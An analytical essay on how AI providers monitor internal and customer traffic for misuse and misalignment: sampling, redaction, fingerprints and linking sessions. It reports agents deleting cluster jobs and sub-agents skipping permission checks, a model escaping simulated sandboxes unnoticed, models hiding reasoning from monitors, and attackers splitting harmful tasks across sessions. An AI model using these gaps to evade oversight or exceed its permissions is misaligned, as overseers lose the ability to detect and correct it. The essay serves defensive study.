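Each monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads, which is far more than researchers could check. A second automated stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and outputs. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying of the rest, around 30 a week, for a researcher to review. Researchers review about 50 cases a week across both monitors.

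To test this stage, Anthropic planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, taken from an internal exercise in which people had staged harmful behaviour. Four of the five reached the end. If the filter keeps 80% of the harmful transcripts and only 5% of all flags, a flag that survives it is 16 times as likely to be harmful as one that enters it. But with only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not run the same test on flags from the outputs-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

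The pipeline lost two real cases at this point. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of misbehaviour. That priority is reasonable with 50 reviews a week, but it makes a monitor's recall a poor guide to what people eventually see.

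### From one action in four to most long sessions

When a monitor samples 25% of actions, its chance of reading at least one action in a session is usually much higher than 25%, because a session usually contains many actions. If an agent takes ten actions, the chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. With three actions, it is 58%.

A monitor that samples one action can also read the actions before it, because each time an agent calls its model, the prompt normally contains the session so far. Random flow sampling had the same advantage over packet sampling, but the AI company does not have to assemble the session itself.

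The monitor does not read anything that happens after the last sampled action. In a ten-action session, it has a 94% chance of seeing a harmful first action, either as a sampled action or as context for a later one, but only a 25% chance of seeing a harmful tenth action. The average over all ten positions is 72%. According to the blogger's account of the August report, about half of the text from the common scaffolds reached this monitor at some point. That is lower than 72%, perhaps because many sessions are short.

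The chance that a harmful session reaches a researcher is the product of its chances of passing each stage. The table assumes that the monitor recognises 90% of the harmful sessions it reads any part of, and that 80% of its correct flags pass the second stage. The table omits the outputs-only monitor.

| Harmful session | Monitor reads part of it | Monitor flags it | Researcher sees it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
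| Ten actions, common scaffold | 94% | 85% | 68% |
| Three actions, common scaffold | 58% | 52% | 42% |
| Three calls, other tool-using traffic | 0.6% | 0.54% | 0.43% |

The short session in thinly sampled traffic has about a 0.43% chance (1 in 230) of reaching a researcher. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 0.48%, whereas sampling ten times as much would raise it to about 4.3%. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the outputs-only monitor would also check 5% of the calls. With 72% recall and the same second stage, that monitor alone would give the session about an 8% chance of reaching a researcher, so it would account for most detections in this traffic.

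Thinly sampled traffic can still be risky. The blogger reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August all occurred where the sampling rate was 0.2%.

### Never, once or at least twice

Anthropic argues that its monitoring doesn't need to catch every harmful act, because a model willing to misbehave would probably do so repeatedly. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities and acts on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it acts exactly once is

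np(1 − p)^(n−1)

This is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). That is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. Even a model with the ideal rate for acting exactly once would therefore more likely than not act either never or at least twice. (The formula printed in Anthropic's footnote leaves out a "1 −", but the percentages are right.)

"Never or at least twice" combines an outcome with no harm and one with repeated harm. When p = 1/n and n is large, the model never acts 37% of the time, acts once 37% of the time and acts more than once 26% of the time. So if it acts at all, there is a 58% chance that it acts only once. The calculation doesn't establish Anthropic's stronger claim that a model which attacked at least once would likely do so multiple times. Whether that is true depends on the expected number of acts, np.

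| Expected number of acts | Never | Once | Twice or more | Twice or more, if the model acts at all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If a model misbehaves at all, it is more likely than not to do so more than once when the expected number of acts exceeds about 1.26. There is good reason to think the expected number would usually be higher than that. Employees use these models heavily, and with a million opportunities, a model would need a rate of around one in a million for a single act to be likely. Anthropic also doubts that Mythos Preview could control its own rate that precisely. If the expected number is very low, harm is unlikely, although the monitor will probably get only one chance to catch any that occurs.

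Independence is the more questionable assumption. A model might act only in one rare situation, or wait for the best opportunity and then stop. Anthropic excludes attacks in which the first act changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones. It also excludes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could, and relies on the argument only for harm it can recover from. Catching a second attempt would be too late if the first had already done irreversible harm.

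The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a different objection to the August version of the argument. He argues that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some kinds of misbehaviour, so a serious attempt might not stand out. The monitor could then flag several attempts and people could still dismiss each one as routine misbehaviour.

Even when a model does misbehave repeatedly, how much this helps detection depends on the sampling rate. In the ten-action sessions above, a second harmful session raises the chance that a researcher sees at least one from 68% to 90%, assuming the misses are independent. In the thinly sampled traffic, it raises the chance from 0.43% to 0.86%. The model would have to misbehave in about 160 such sessions for detection to become more likely than not, and in nearly 700 for the chance to reach 95%.

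### Gaps that repetition cannot close

Those 700 sessions would eventually produce a flag, but a monitor that never receives a person's traffic has no chance of detecting misbehaviour by an agent, however often the agent misbehaves.

The security blogger recounts an example from the August report. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring didn't cover it. Because of some old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents either. One sub-agent deleted many jobs.

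People noticed the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. The researchers' weekly review also missed the two earlier deletions by Mythos Preview, but those had left transcripts, so Anthropic could later work out how the pipeline had handled them.

In its April report, Anthropic compared incomplete coverage to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall. The comparison is fair if harmful acts fall inside and outside the covered traffic at random. If monitoring covers 80% of agents and each harmful act by a covered agent has a 68% chance of reaching a researcher, ten acts by ten randomly chosen agents would almost certainly produce at least one detection. But if a single agent commits all ten, there is a 20% chance that it is an uncovered agent and none of the acts will be detected.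 This can happen even if the model doesn't detect or exploit the gap. In the cluster incident, the sub-agents were outside the monitoring from the moment they started.

A gap in logging also limits what a company can infer from finding no misuse in its records. The rule of three gives no upper limit on the rate of misuse in traffic that had no chance of being sampled, and employees whose use is unlogged may well do different work from the rest.

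Anthropic found a much larger gap in its defences against misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the security blogger, this involved roughly 50,000 people, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags. The missing flags could look like an absence of misuse. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it still had. Outside deliberate safety testing, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

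For agents on the cluster, Anthropic first added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. However, in August its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which would close some gaps before an agent starts work.

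## What redaction removes

Unlike sampling, redaction leaves part of every transcript for a monitor to read, so how much it hurts detection depends on whether the removed text contained evidence of harm.

### One fraud transcript, redacted five ways

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a text message from "Daniel Reyes, Northgate Bank fraud team" to Margaret Hill, a 74-year-old customer. The message should tell her that criminals have got into her account and that she must move £8,200 to a safe account today without telling anyone. He supplies the account number and says the message is for a staff training course. An hour later he pastes in her reply, in which she says her daughter has told her to phone the bank first, and he wants an answer that will change her mind. The model's written reasoning includes the point that a training course would not produce a real reply, but the model writes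 the answer anyway.

| Redaction | What a monitor could still conclude | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Masking every identifier with the same blank | Someone posing as a bank is pressing a customer to move money in secret | Who is who, and whether two account numbers match |
| Replacing each identifier with a consistent pseudonym | The same, plus which names and numbers recur | Which bank to warn, and whether other frauds used the account |
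| Deleting passages with financial details | Someone at a bank wants a customer to trust a message | The demand for money, and so probably the fraud |
| Dropping the model's reasoning | Nearly everything, because the prompts and outputs are intact | The model's doubts about the training course |
| Replacing the text with a summary or fingerprint | That this is a bank scam, if the summary mentions it or the fingerprint matches a known one | The words themselves, so nobody can check the conclusion |

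A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a text in such a way that similar texts get similar codes.

What the monitor can detect depends on which field the provider removes. If the provider removed the man's prompts instead of the model's reasoning, the monitor would see only two messages to a bank customer, which could plausibly be material for a training course.

### A redacted record holds no new evidence

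Redaction cannot raise the highest recall achievable at a given false-positive rate, because anyone with the original transcript can redact it and run the same test. Redaction leaves that recall unchanged if the removed part adds no evidence to what remains, meaning that, given the remaining text, the removed part is equally likely in harmful and harmless transcripts.

Redaction can make detection much worse when the removed text contained evidence. Suppose 90% of fraud transcripts and 2% of harmless ones contain a request to transfer money, while 80% of fraud transcripts and 1% of harmless ones contain a request for secrecy. Suppose also that the two requests occur independently within each group. A monitor that flags only transcripts with both requests has a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If the provider deletes every passage about secrecy, the monitor can use only the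 transfer requests. Flagging every transcript that contains one would raise recall to 90% but produce 100 times as many false positives. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.02%, the monitor could flag only a random 1% of those transcripts, and recall would fall to 0.9%.

Masking Margaret Hill's name, by contrast, would cost nothing unless fraud victims were more likely than other customers to be called Margaret Hill.

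Sometimes the evidence is a match between two items that mean little separately. The account number in the scam message is almost no evidence by itself, but if the man had given the same number as his own in an earlier question, the match would all but prove the fraud. A reviewer can still see that match if redaction replaces each account number with a consistent pseudonym, but not if it replaces them all with the same blank.

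Real monitors can depart from this principle because they are not the best possible tests. A classifier trained on a handful of frauds that happened to mention Northgate might wrongly flag Northgate's genuine customers, and masking bank names would then improve it. Redaction can also reduce a classifier's accuracy by more than the lost evidence would explain, if its training data did not include text full of blanks and placeholders.

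### Removing names from medical notes

Much of the evidence on real classifiers comes from medicine, where hospitals strip identifiers from records before sharing them with researchers. In *Impact of De-Identification on Clinical Text Classification*, Obeid and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognise altered mental status, such as confusion, in 1,113 emergency department notes. Their software replaced 1,795 words or other tokens that could identify someone, fewer than two per note. They tested neural networks and older models that count words, and found no significant difference in performance between the original and de-identified notes.

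A patient's name has almost nothing to do with whether the patient is confused, so the principle predicts this result. The test was also easy, because so few changes were made to each note. Meystre and colleagues (2014) looked at the text itself and found that de-identification altered between 1.2% and 3% of the clinical concepts in it. For example, software can mistake a disease named after a doctor for a person's name.

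*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* reviews later work by Lothritz and colleagues, who tried several kinds of de-identification on eight language tasks outside medicine. De-identification slightly harmed the models' performance, and they did best on text with pseudonyms.

The same review describes one much larger loss, in models that Yeniterzi and colleagues trained on health records with invented identifiers and tested on unaltered records. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.862 to 0.728. The models' task was to find identifiers, so they had to learn from the invented words. An AI company could have the same problem if it trained a monitor on redacted transcripts and then used it on live traffic, although the loss should be smaller if the monitor is looking for fraud rather than identifiers.

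Realistic substitutes keep text closer to the text a monitor was trained on. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) replaced the identifiers in 1,123 queries either with labels such as "[PERSON]" or with invented names and numbers of the right type. A language model scored how similar each version was in meaning to the original. The invented values scored 94.85% and the labels 81.59%. The score doesn't directly measure a monitor's recall, but a monitor trained on ordinary text would probably work better on the invented values. However, investigators could mistake an invented account number for a real one unless the provider marks it.

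### When the identifier is the evidence

Suppose a user asks a model to work out from photographs when Emma Clarke leaves work and which way she walks home. The user could be Emma Clarke, worried about how much she gives away online, or a former partner under a court order to stay away from her. Once the provider masks the name, the monitor cannot tell the two requests apart. If the provider replaced names with consistent pseudonyms instead, the monitor could at least recognise the harmless case, because the account holder and the person in the photographs would have the same pseudonym.

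Hacking raises the same difficulty. Security staff use models to scan their employer's servers for weaknesses, and a criminal can ask for the same scan of a hospital's servers. The target's address may be the only difference. Suppose 1,000 customers request scans and 10 target systems that belong to someone else. A monitor that sees the addresses can compare them with a list of the systems each customer owns. If the addresses are masked, the monitor can only flag all 1,000 customers with a precision of 1%, flag a random few, or flag nobody.

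Redaction software is particularly good at removing email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network), because they follow strict formats. These identifiers are often the evidence that an investigator of hacking needs most. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested a program that customers can run on their own computers to redact prompts before a provider receives them. Even its simplest version, which only looks for fixed patterns, removed every email address and IP address in the test documents.

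A provider can preserve some of the useful information by working out the relevant fact before it redacts. It could replace an address with "hospital server, not owned by this customer", or a name with "same person as the account holder". Jathanna's software does something similar when a user asks about restaurants near a street address. It changes the house number by two to eight, which hides the home but keeps the neighbourhood. For messages that mention sensitive subjects such as abortion or domestic violence, it replaces the location completely.

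However, every detail left after redaction reveals something, and ordinary details can identify a person when combined. Jathanna cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together can single out 87% of people in the United States.

### Errors in both directions

Redaction software also makes mistakes. When it misses an identifier, the identifier stays in the record, which harms privacy but doesn't reduce the information available for monitoring. Agyemang and colleagues combined their fixed patterns with a model that recognises names, and still missed 12.3% of people's names, 25.9% of organisations' names and 79.8% of employee ID numbers. Their test documents were built from templates with invented details, so the rates for real prompts may differ.

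If the software misses 12.3% of names and its misses are independent, a name that appears five times in a transcript has a 48% chance of being left in at least once. With consistent pseudonyms, that one miss can identify the person throughout the text.

Some descriptions identify a person without giving a name, such as a reference to a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. The redactor left 11% of these descriptions intact and left at least a four-character fragment of 95%. The 95% figure probably overstates the leak, because many of the fragments would identify nobody by themselves.

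Removing too much text harms detection. A redactor can mistake a nine-digit order number for an American bank's routing number, since about 10% of random nine-digit numbers pass the arithmetic check for one. Place names are harder because the right choice depends on the sentence. Jathanna's software is designed to keep "Wyoming" in a question about the state's tax benefits and to replace it in a sentence about where somebody lives. If a redactor removed a town's name from a conversation about poisoning its water, a reviewer might see only a general question about water treatment.

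### Disguising numbers instead of words

Payment companies can disguise a record by transforming the numbers in it. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles published a set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, for developing fraud detectors. To keep the details confidential, they replaced every feature except the time and amount of each payment with principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, and the researchers did not publish the weights or say what those features were.

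This kind of transformation can hide what the features mean without making fraud harder to detect. If there are as many components as original features, anyone with the weights could reverse the transformation, so the data loses no evidence and the best possible test is as good as before. The data can lose evidence if the publisher drops some components. People who use this method normally drop the ones that vary least across the data, and a rare type of fraud might show up mainly in those.

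Many researchers have trained working fraud detectors on the disguised payments, but outsiders cannot measure how much the disguise weakened those detectors because the original features are not public. Comparing detectors by accuracy would not help either, because only 0.17% of the payments are fraudulent and a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time.

Disguising the data hinders people more than software. An analyst who sees that a payment has an unusual value for component 14 cannot ask the cardholder about it, and a bank could hardly give that value as the reason for blocking a card. The dataset also omits card numbers, so nobody can group the payments by card.

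### Searching for known attacks by fingerprint

Large companies such as Microsoft run several AI services, and privacy rules can prevent one service from showing a suspicious prompt to the others. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a way for the services to share fingerprints of these prompts instead. The researchers designed it for prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into a model's input to override the ones it is supposed to follow. They count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection.

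The software first replaces names, account numbers and other identifiers with placeholders. A language model then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software reduces each number to a single bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, it flips some of the bits at random, which is a form of differential privacy. It keeps each bit with probability

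e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α is a setting that the company chooses. A higher α means less noise. At α = 2, the software flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 in a fingerprint of 768. Another service can fingerprint its own prompts in the same way and look for any that differ from the shared one in few positions. Two unrelated fingerprints of this length differ in about 384.

Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older type of fingerprint that depends on the exact words. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite known attacks to different degrees. Both methods worked almost perfectly when GPT-4o replaced up to ten words. When it paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94 and SimHash's was 0.77.

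Half of the pairs in that test were attacks, a far higher share than in real traffic. BinaryShield's recall of 95% and precision of 92% imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a search through 100,000 harmless prompts would return about 8,000 false matches for every shared fingerprint. A service would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more of the paraphrases.

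In a second, more realistic test, Gill and colleagues hid attacks among real chatbot conversations, 100,000 entries in all, and ranked the entries by their similarity to a paraphrase of each attack. BinaryShield ranked the right entry first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for unprotected embeddings. The right entry was in the top five 92.9% of the time, compared with 96.5%. A reviewer with time to open five candidates would therefore miss few additional matches because of the privacy protection. But every search in this test had a match. In practice many searches would have none, and the ranking would still produce five candidates for somebody to check.

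More noise makes the fingerprints much less useful. These results are for 50,000 entries:

| α | Bits flipped | Right match ranked first | Right match in top five |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| 1 | 27% | 44% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% | 90% |
| Unprotected embeddings | none | 86% | 97% |

The privacy protection is also weaker than these values of α suggest, because α applies to each bit separately. The formal limit on what a whole 768-bit fingerprint can reveal is 768 times looser. Gill and colleagues did not test whether somebody could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

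The placeholders may remove some useful evidence before the software calculates the embedding. People's names were the most common identifiers it found in the attack prompts. Some probably belong to fictional characters that the model is told to play, and these names can help identify a widely copied attack.

Even without noise or placeholders, a fingerprint search only finds attacks similar to ones somebody has already recognised. It would connect the Northgate message to an earlier scam with similar wording, but it could not identify the first scam of its kind.

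### Dropping the model's reasoning

In the Northgate case, the prompts and outputs contained nearly all the evidence, so the provider could drop the model's reasoning without losing much evidence. Dropping the reasoning is more likely to remove important evidence in cases of misbehaviour. When an agent deletes another team's files, its actions may look the same whether it did so by mistake or deliberately, and its written reasoning may be the only evidence that distinguishes the two.

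Baker and colleagues showed in March 2025 that monitors could use a model's reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) tested the idea more broadly and found that, in practical settings, monitors with access to reasoning outperform those that see only actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and the leading models at the time were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

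Access to reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The best possible test would give an unreliable explanation only the weight it deserves, but a real monitor may give it too much.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before their release. The tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in newer models, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures.

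AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor was given the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

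These figures cover only a monitor that saw actions, so they do not measure how much seeing the reasoning would have helped. They also combine two abilities, escaping and avoiding notice, so a model that improved only at escaping would raise them.

The reasoning itself may be losing value as evidence. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

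OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. It also reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

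If that happens, dropping the reasoning from transcripts will hurt detection less, because the reasoning will contain less evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Dropping the reasoning is likely to hurt detection most when the model has to plan at length but each of its actions looks ordinary.

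## Harmful work split across sessions and accounts

A monitor that scores each session separately can miss a campaign even when sampling and redaction have removed nothing from the record, because the evidence may lie in how the sessions relate to each other.

Large harmful projects, like other large projects, consist mostly of ordinary work. A phishing operation, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, needs a web page with a login form and software that sends email, and so do thousands of honest businesses. If honest and dishonest customers would ask for a login page in the same words, no monitor can tell their sessions apart. Requests for both the page and the email software are rarer than requests for either one, but even the combination doesn't prove misuse, because companies hire security consultants to send their staff mock phishing emails.

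In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets by presenting the operation to the model as small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

Splitting a project can also make models more willing to help with it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful goals, across 1,080 trials. They counted an attack as successful if the model supplied at least half of what the goal required. The success rate was 18.7% when they asked for everything in one prompt, 26% when they spread the request over one conversation and 37.4% when they used separate sessions. Some models were no more helpful when the task was split. Models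 also refused less often in separate sessions, so a monitor would have fewer refusals to notice.

### How weak evidence adds up

A session from a harmful project may still look slightly more suspicious than an ordinary one. Suppose a monitor scores every session, and the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. When d is 0.5, the curves overlap by about 80%. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the monitor has to set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and only about 3% of harmful sessions score that high.

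Now suppose the monitor knows which sessions belong together and adds up the scores of n of them. The gap between the average harmful total and the average harmless total is nd. Random variation grows only by a factor of √n, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The separation between the totals is therefore nd/√n, which equals

d√n

With 25 linked sessions, the separation is 2.5, and a monitor that flags 1% of harmless groups catches about 57% of harmful ones. Grouping sessions also reduces false alarms. If a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100,000 false alarms when the monitor scores sessions one at a time, but about 4,000 when it scores them in groups of 25.

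A monitor that judges each of a campaign's 25 sessions separately does worse than one that adds up the evidence across them. With a recall of 3.4% per session, it would flag at least one session in 58% of campaigns, but it would also flag at least one session for 22% of harmless users with 25 sessions each. If it were limited to flagging 1% of those users, it would catch about 5% of campaigns.

Sampling sessions at random undoes much of the benefit of linking them. If the provider keeps only a tenth of the sessions, it can add up evidence from an average of only 2.5 sessions in a 25-session campaign, and recall falls back to about 6%.

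| Sessions in the campaign | Recall if all are kept | Recall if a random tenth are kept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 57% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99% | 23% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 80% |

These figures hold only if every linked session is part of the campaign. If the same account also contains 75 harmless sessions and the monitor adds up all 100 scores, the separation falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and recall falls from 57% to 14%.

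They also assume that the scores are independent. Some honest users do work that always looks a little suspicious, such as testing a company's defences, and adding up more of their sessions doesn't make them look more innocent. If scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, recall with 25 sessions is about 17%, and more sessions can't raise it above 23%. A provider could reduce this problem by comparing each user with others who do similar work.

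### Sampling sessions or whole accounts

Suppose a campaign consists of ten sessions from one account, and a monitor can recognise it only by seeing at least five of them together. A random 10% sample of sessions would include five or more of them only about 0.16% of the time. For an even chance of getting five, the provider would have to sample about 45% of all sessions.

If the provider instead read every session from 10% of accounts, it would have a 10% chance of seeing all ten sessions from this account. Its chance of detecting the campaign would be up to 10%, about 60 times higher than with session sampling, for roughly the same amount of reading.

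Session sampling works better when any one session would be enough to reveal the campaign. A 10% sample of sessions has a 65% chance of including at least one of a campaign's ten sessions, whereas a 10% sample of accounts has only a 10% chance of including the account responsible. Session sampling is also usually better for measuring how common a harm is, because sessions from one account tend to be alike.

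A provider could divide its reading between the two methods, or score every session using little compute and then read the full history of the accounts with the highest totals, if it still has that history. Choosing a new random 10% of accounts each month would help with long campaigns. If each month of a six-month campaign contained enough evidence to identify it, the provider would have a 47% chance of reading at least one of those months.

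Account sampling loses its advantage if the ten sessions come from ten accounts. Unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together and sample them as a group, its chance of seeing five of the sessions is again 0.16%.

### Adding up cash and card payments

Banks have long had to deal with people who split transactions. US banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000, so someone might try to avoid a report by depositing $6,000 at each of two branches on the same day. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank that knows both deposits are by or on behalf of the same person must treat them as a single deposit of $12,000. The bank must total the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, across all its domestic branches over one business day.

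The phrase "on behalf of" extends the rule to someone who sends two friends to the counter. The rule links deposits by the person they are for, which is harder to change than an account number. But the bank has to know about the connection, and the rule doesn't add Monday's $6,000 to Tuesday's.

A separate law partly closes these gaps by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money comes from a legal source. According to FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

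The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, so banks file many reports on lawful business. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed the Treasury's financial crimes office to raise it (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). A Senate Banking Committee bill, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to $30,000. Banks would then file fewer reports, but people could move three times as much cash in a day without triggering one.

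Card companies use running totals differently, as evidence for a classifier. Whitrow and colleagues proposed this approach in a 2009 paper. For each new payment, the software counts the cardholder's payments over a fixed period, such as the previous 24 hours, and adds up their value. It can limit these totals to similar payments, such as those in the same country or at the same type of shop. A €400 payment that looks normal by itself may look suspicious if it is the cardholder's ninth that day.

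Whitrow and colleagues detected 28% more fraud by giving these totals to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, according to *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019). The totals helped in many but not all of the original tests, and the length of the period made a large difference.

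Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, tested similar totals on 236,735 European card payments, using periods from one hour to a week. They measured the money saved, defined as the fraud prevented minus the cost of investigating alerts. Adding the totals to the details of each payment roughly doubled the savings on average. However, 1.5% of the tested payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.025% in the full set of 120 million, so the savings on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

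All these calculations need a linking key, so nobody could repeat them on the disguised card payments from the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

A total also hides the order of events. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a thief who tests a stolen card with small payments before emptying the account with large ones. Their method scores each payment together with the two before it on the same card, and also with the two before it at the same shop terminal. It looks for sequences that resemble earlier frauds and sequences that differ from normal spending. But 20% to 40% of payments, depending on the sequence length, had too little history for the method to work. This would also be a problem for an AI provider with many new accounts.

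### Why harmful knowledge has no running total

A provider can't add up the harmful knowledge a user gains across sessions the way a bank adds up deposits, because knowledge has no unit like the dollar. Two $6,000 deposits always total $12,000, but someone who gets the same instructions from a model twice knows no more than they did after the first time. Nine pieces of a ten-piece project may be worthless without the tenth, or nearly as good as the whole to someone who already knows the missing one. A provider usually can't see what its users already know or what they have learned from a competitor's model.

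Another difference is that dividing cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold is itself a crime, whereas most people who use coding agents divide programming projects into sessions. Splitting the work is therefore almost no evidence of intent on its own.

A total of suspicion scores, like the one behind the d√n formula, could replace a total in dollars. But a hundred mildly suspicious sessions about unrelated subjects could produce the same total as a hundred that serve one plan. Researchers have tried several ways of tracking content instead, which differ in how much of the record the provider must keep and how widely it must link sessions.

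### Rereading one conversation

In the simplest approach, the monitor rereads the conversation so far whenever something new happens. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. One part of the benchmark covers harmful tasks that a user split into smaller requests within a single conversation. That part started from 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests in an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tool results.

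Besides recall, the researchers measured whether the monitor's first flag came at a useful time, which they defined as between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results on the divided tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor judged | Recall | First flag at a useful time |
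|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's current message, with nothing else visible | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation visible | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts that a first pass chose from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The first and third rows show the effect of memory most clearly, because both monitors judged the agent's latest action but only one was given the earlier conversation. Access to that conversation raised recall by 16 percentage points. The monitor without it still caught more than three quarters of the harmful tasks, probably because once the agent had begun the harmful part, its messages often looked harmful on their own.

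Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing. A flag at that stage could interrupt legitimate work if the monitor blocks agents automatically, but it would still be useful to an investigator reading the transcript the next day. The timing results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose it on separate transcripts, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

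The benchmark also includes conversations in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the harmful part. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as errors, since the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for misuse might still want them, because a refused request is evidence of the user's intent.

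These monitors need the full text of the conversation until it ends. The experiment doesn't show that a provider could delete the text and keep only extracts. The fourth row suggests that a monitor can judge from extracts with little loss, but the first pass chose those extracts by rereading the full conversation at every step. The monitors also have no memory of other sessions, even from the same user. A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for most providers, since traffic of 10 million a day would produce a million false flags.

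Agents can also spread misbehaviour over time. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent worked on a hidden task across several proposed changes to a company's software. Showing monitors more of the history didn't expose the task, but a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up did. Defenders have an advantage here that they lack with misuse, where the finished product exists only on the attacker's computer. The agent's changes all end up in software that the company holds and can inspect as a whole.

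### Remembering what each user has obtained

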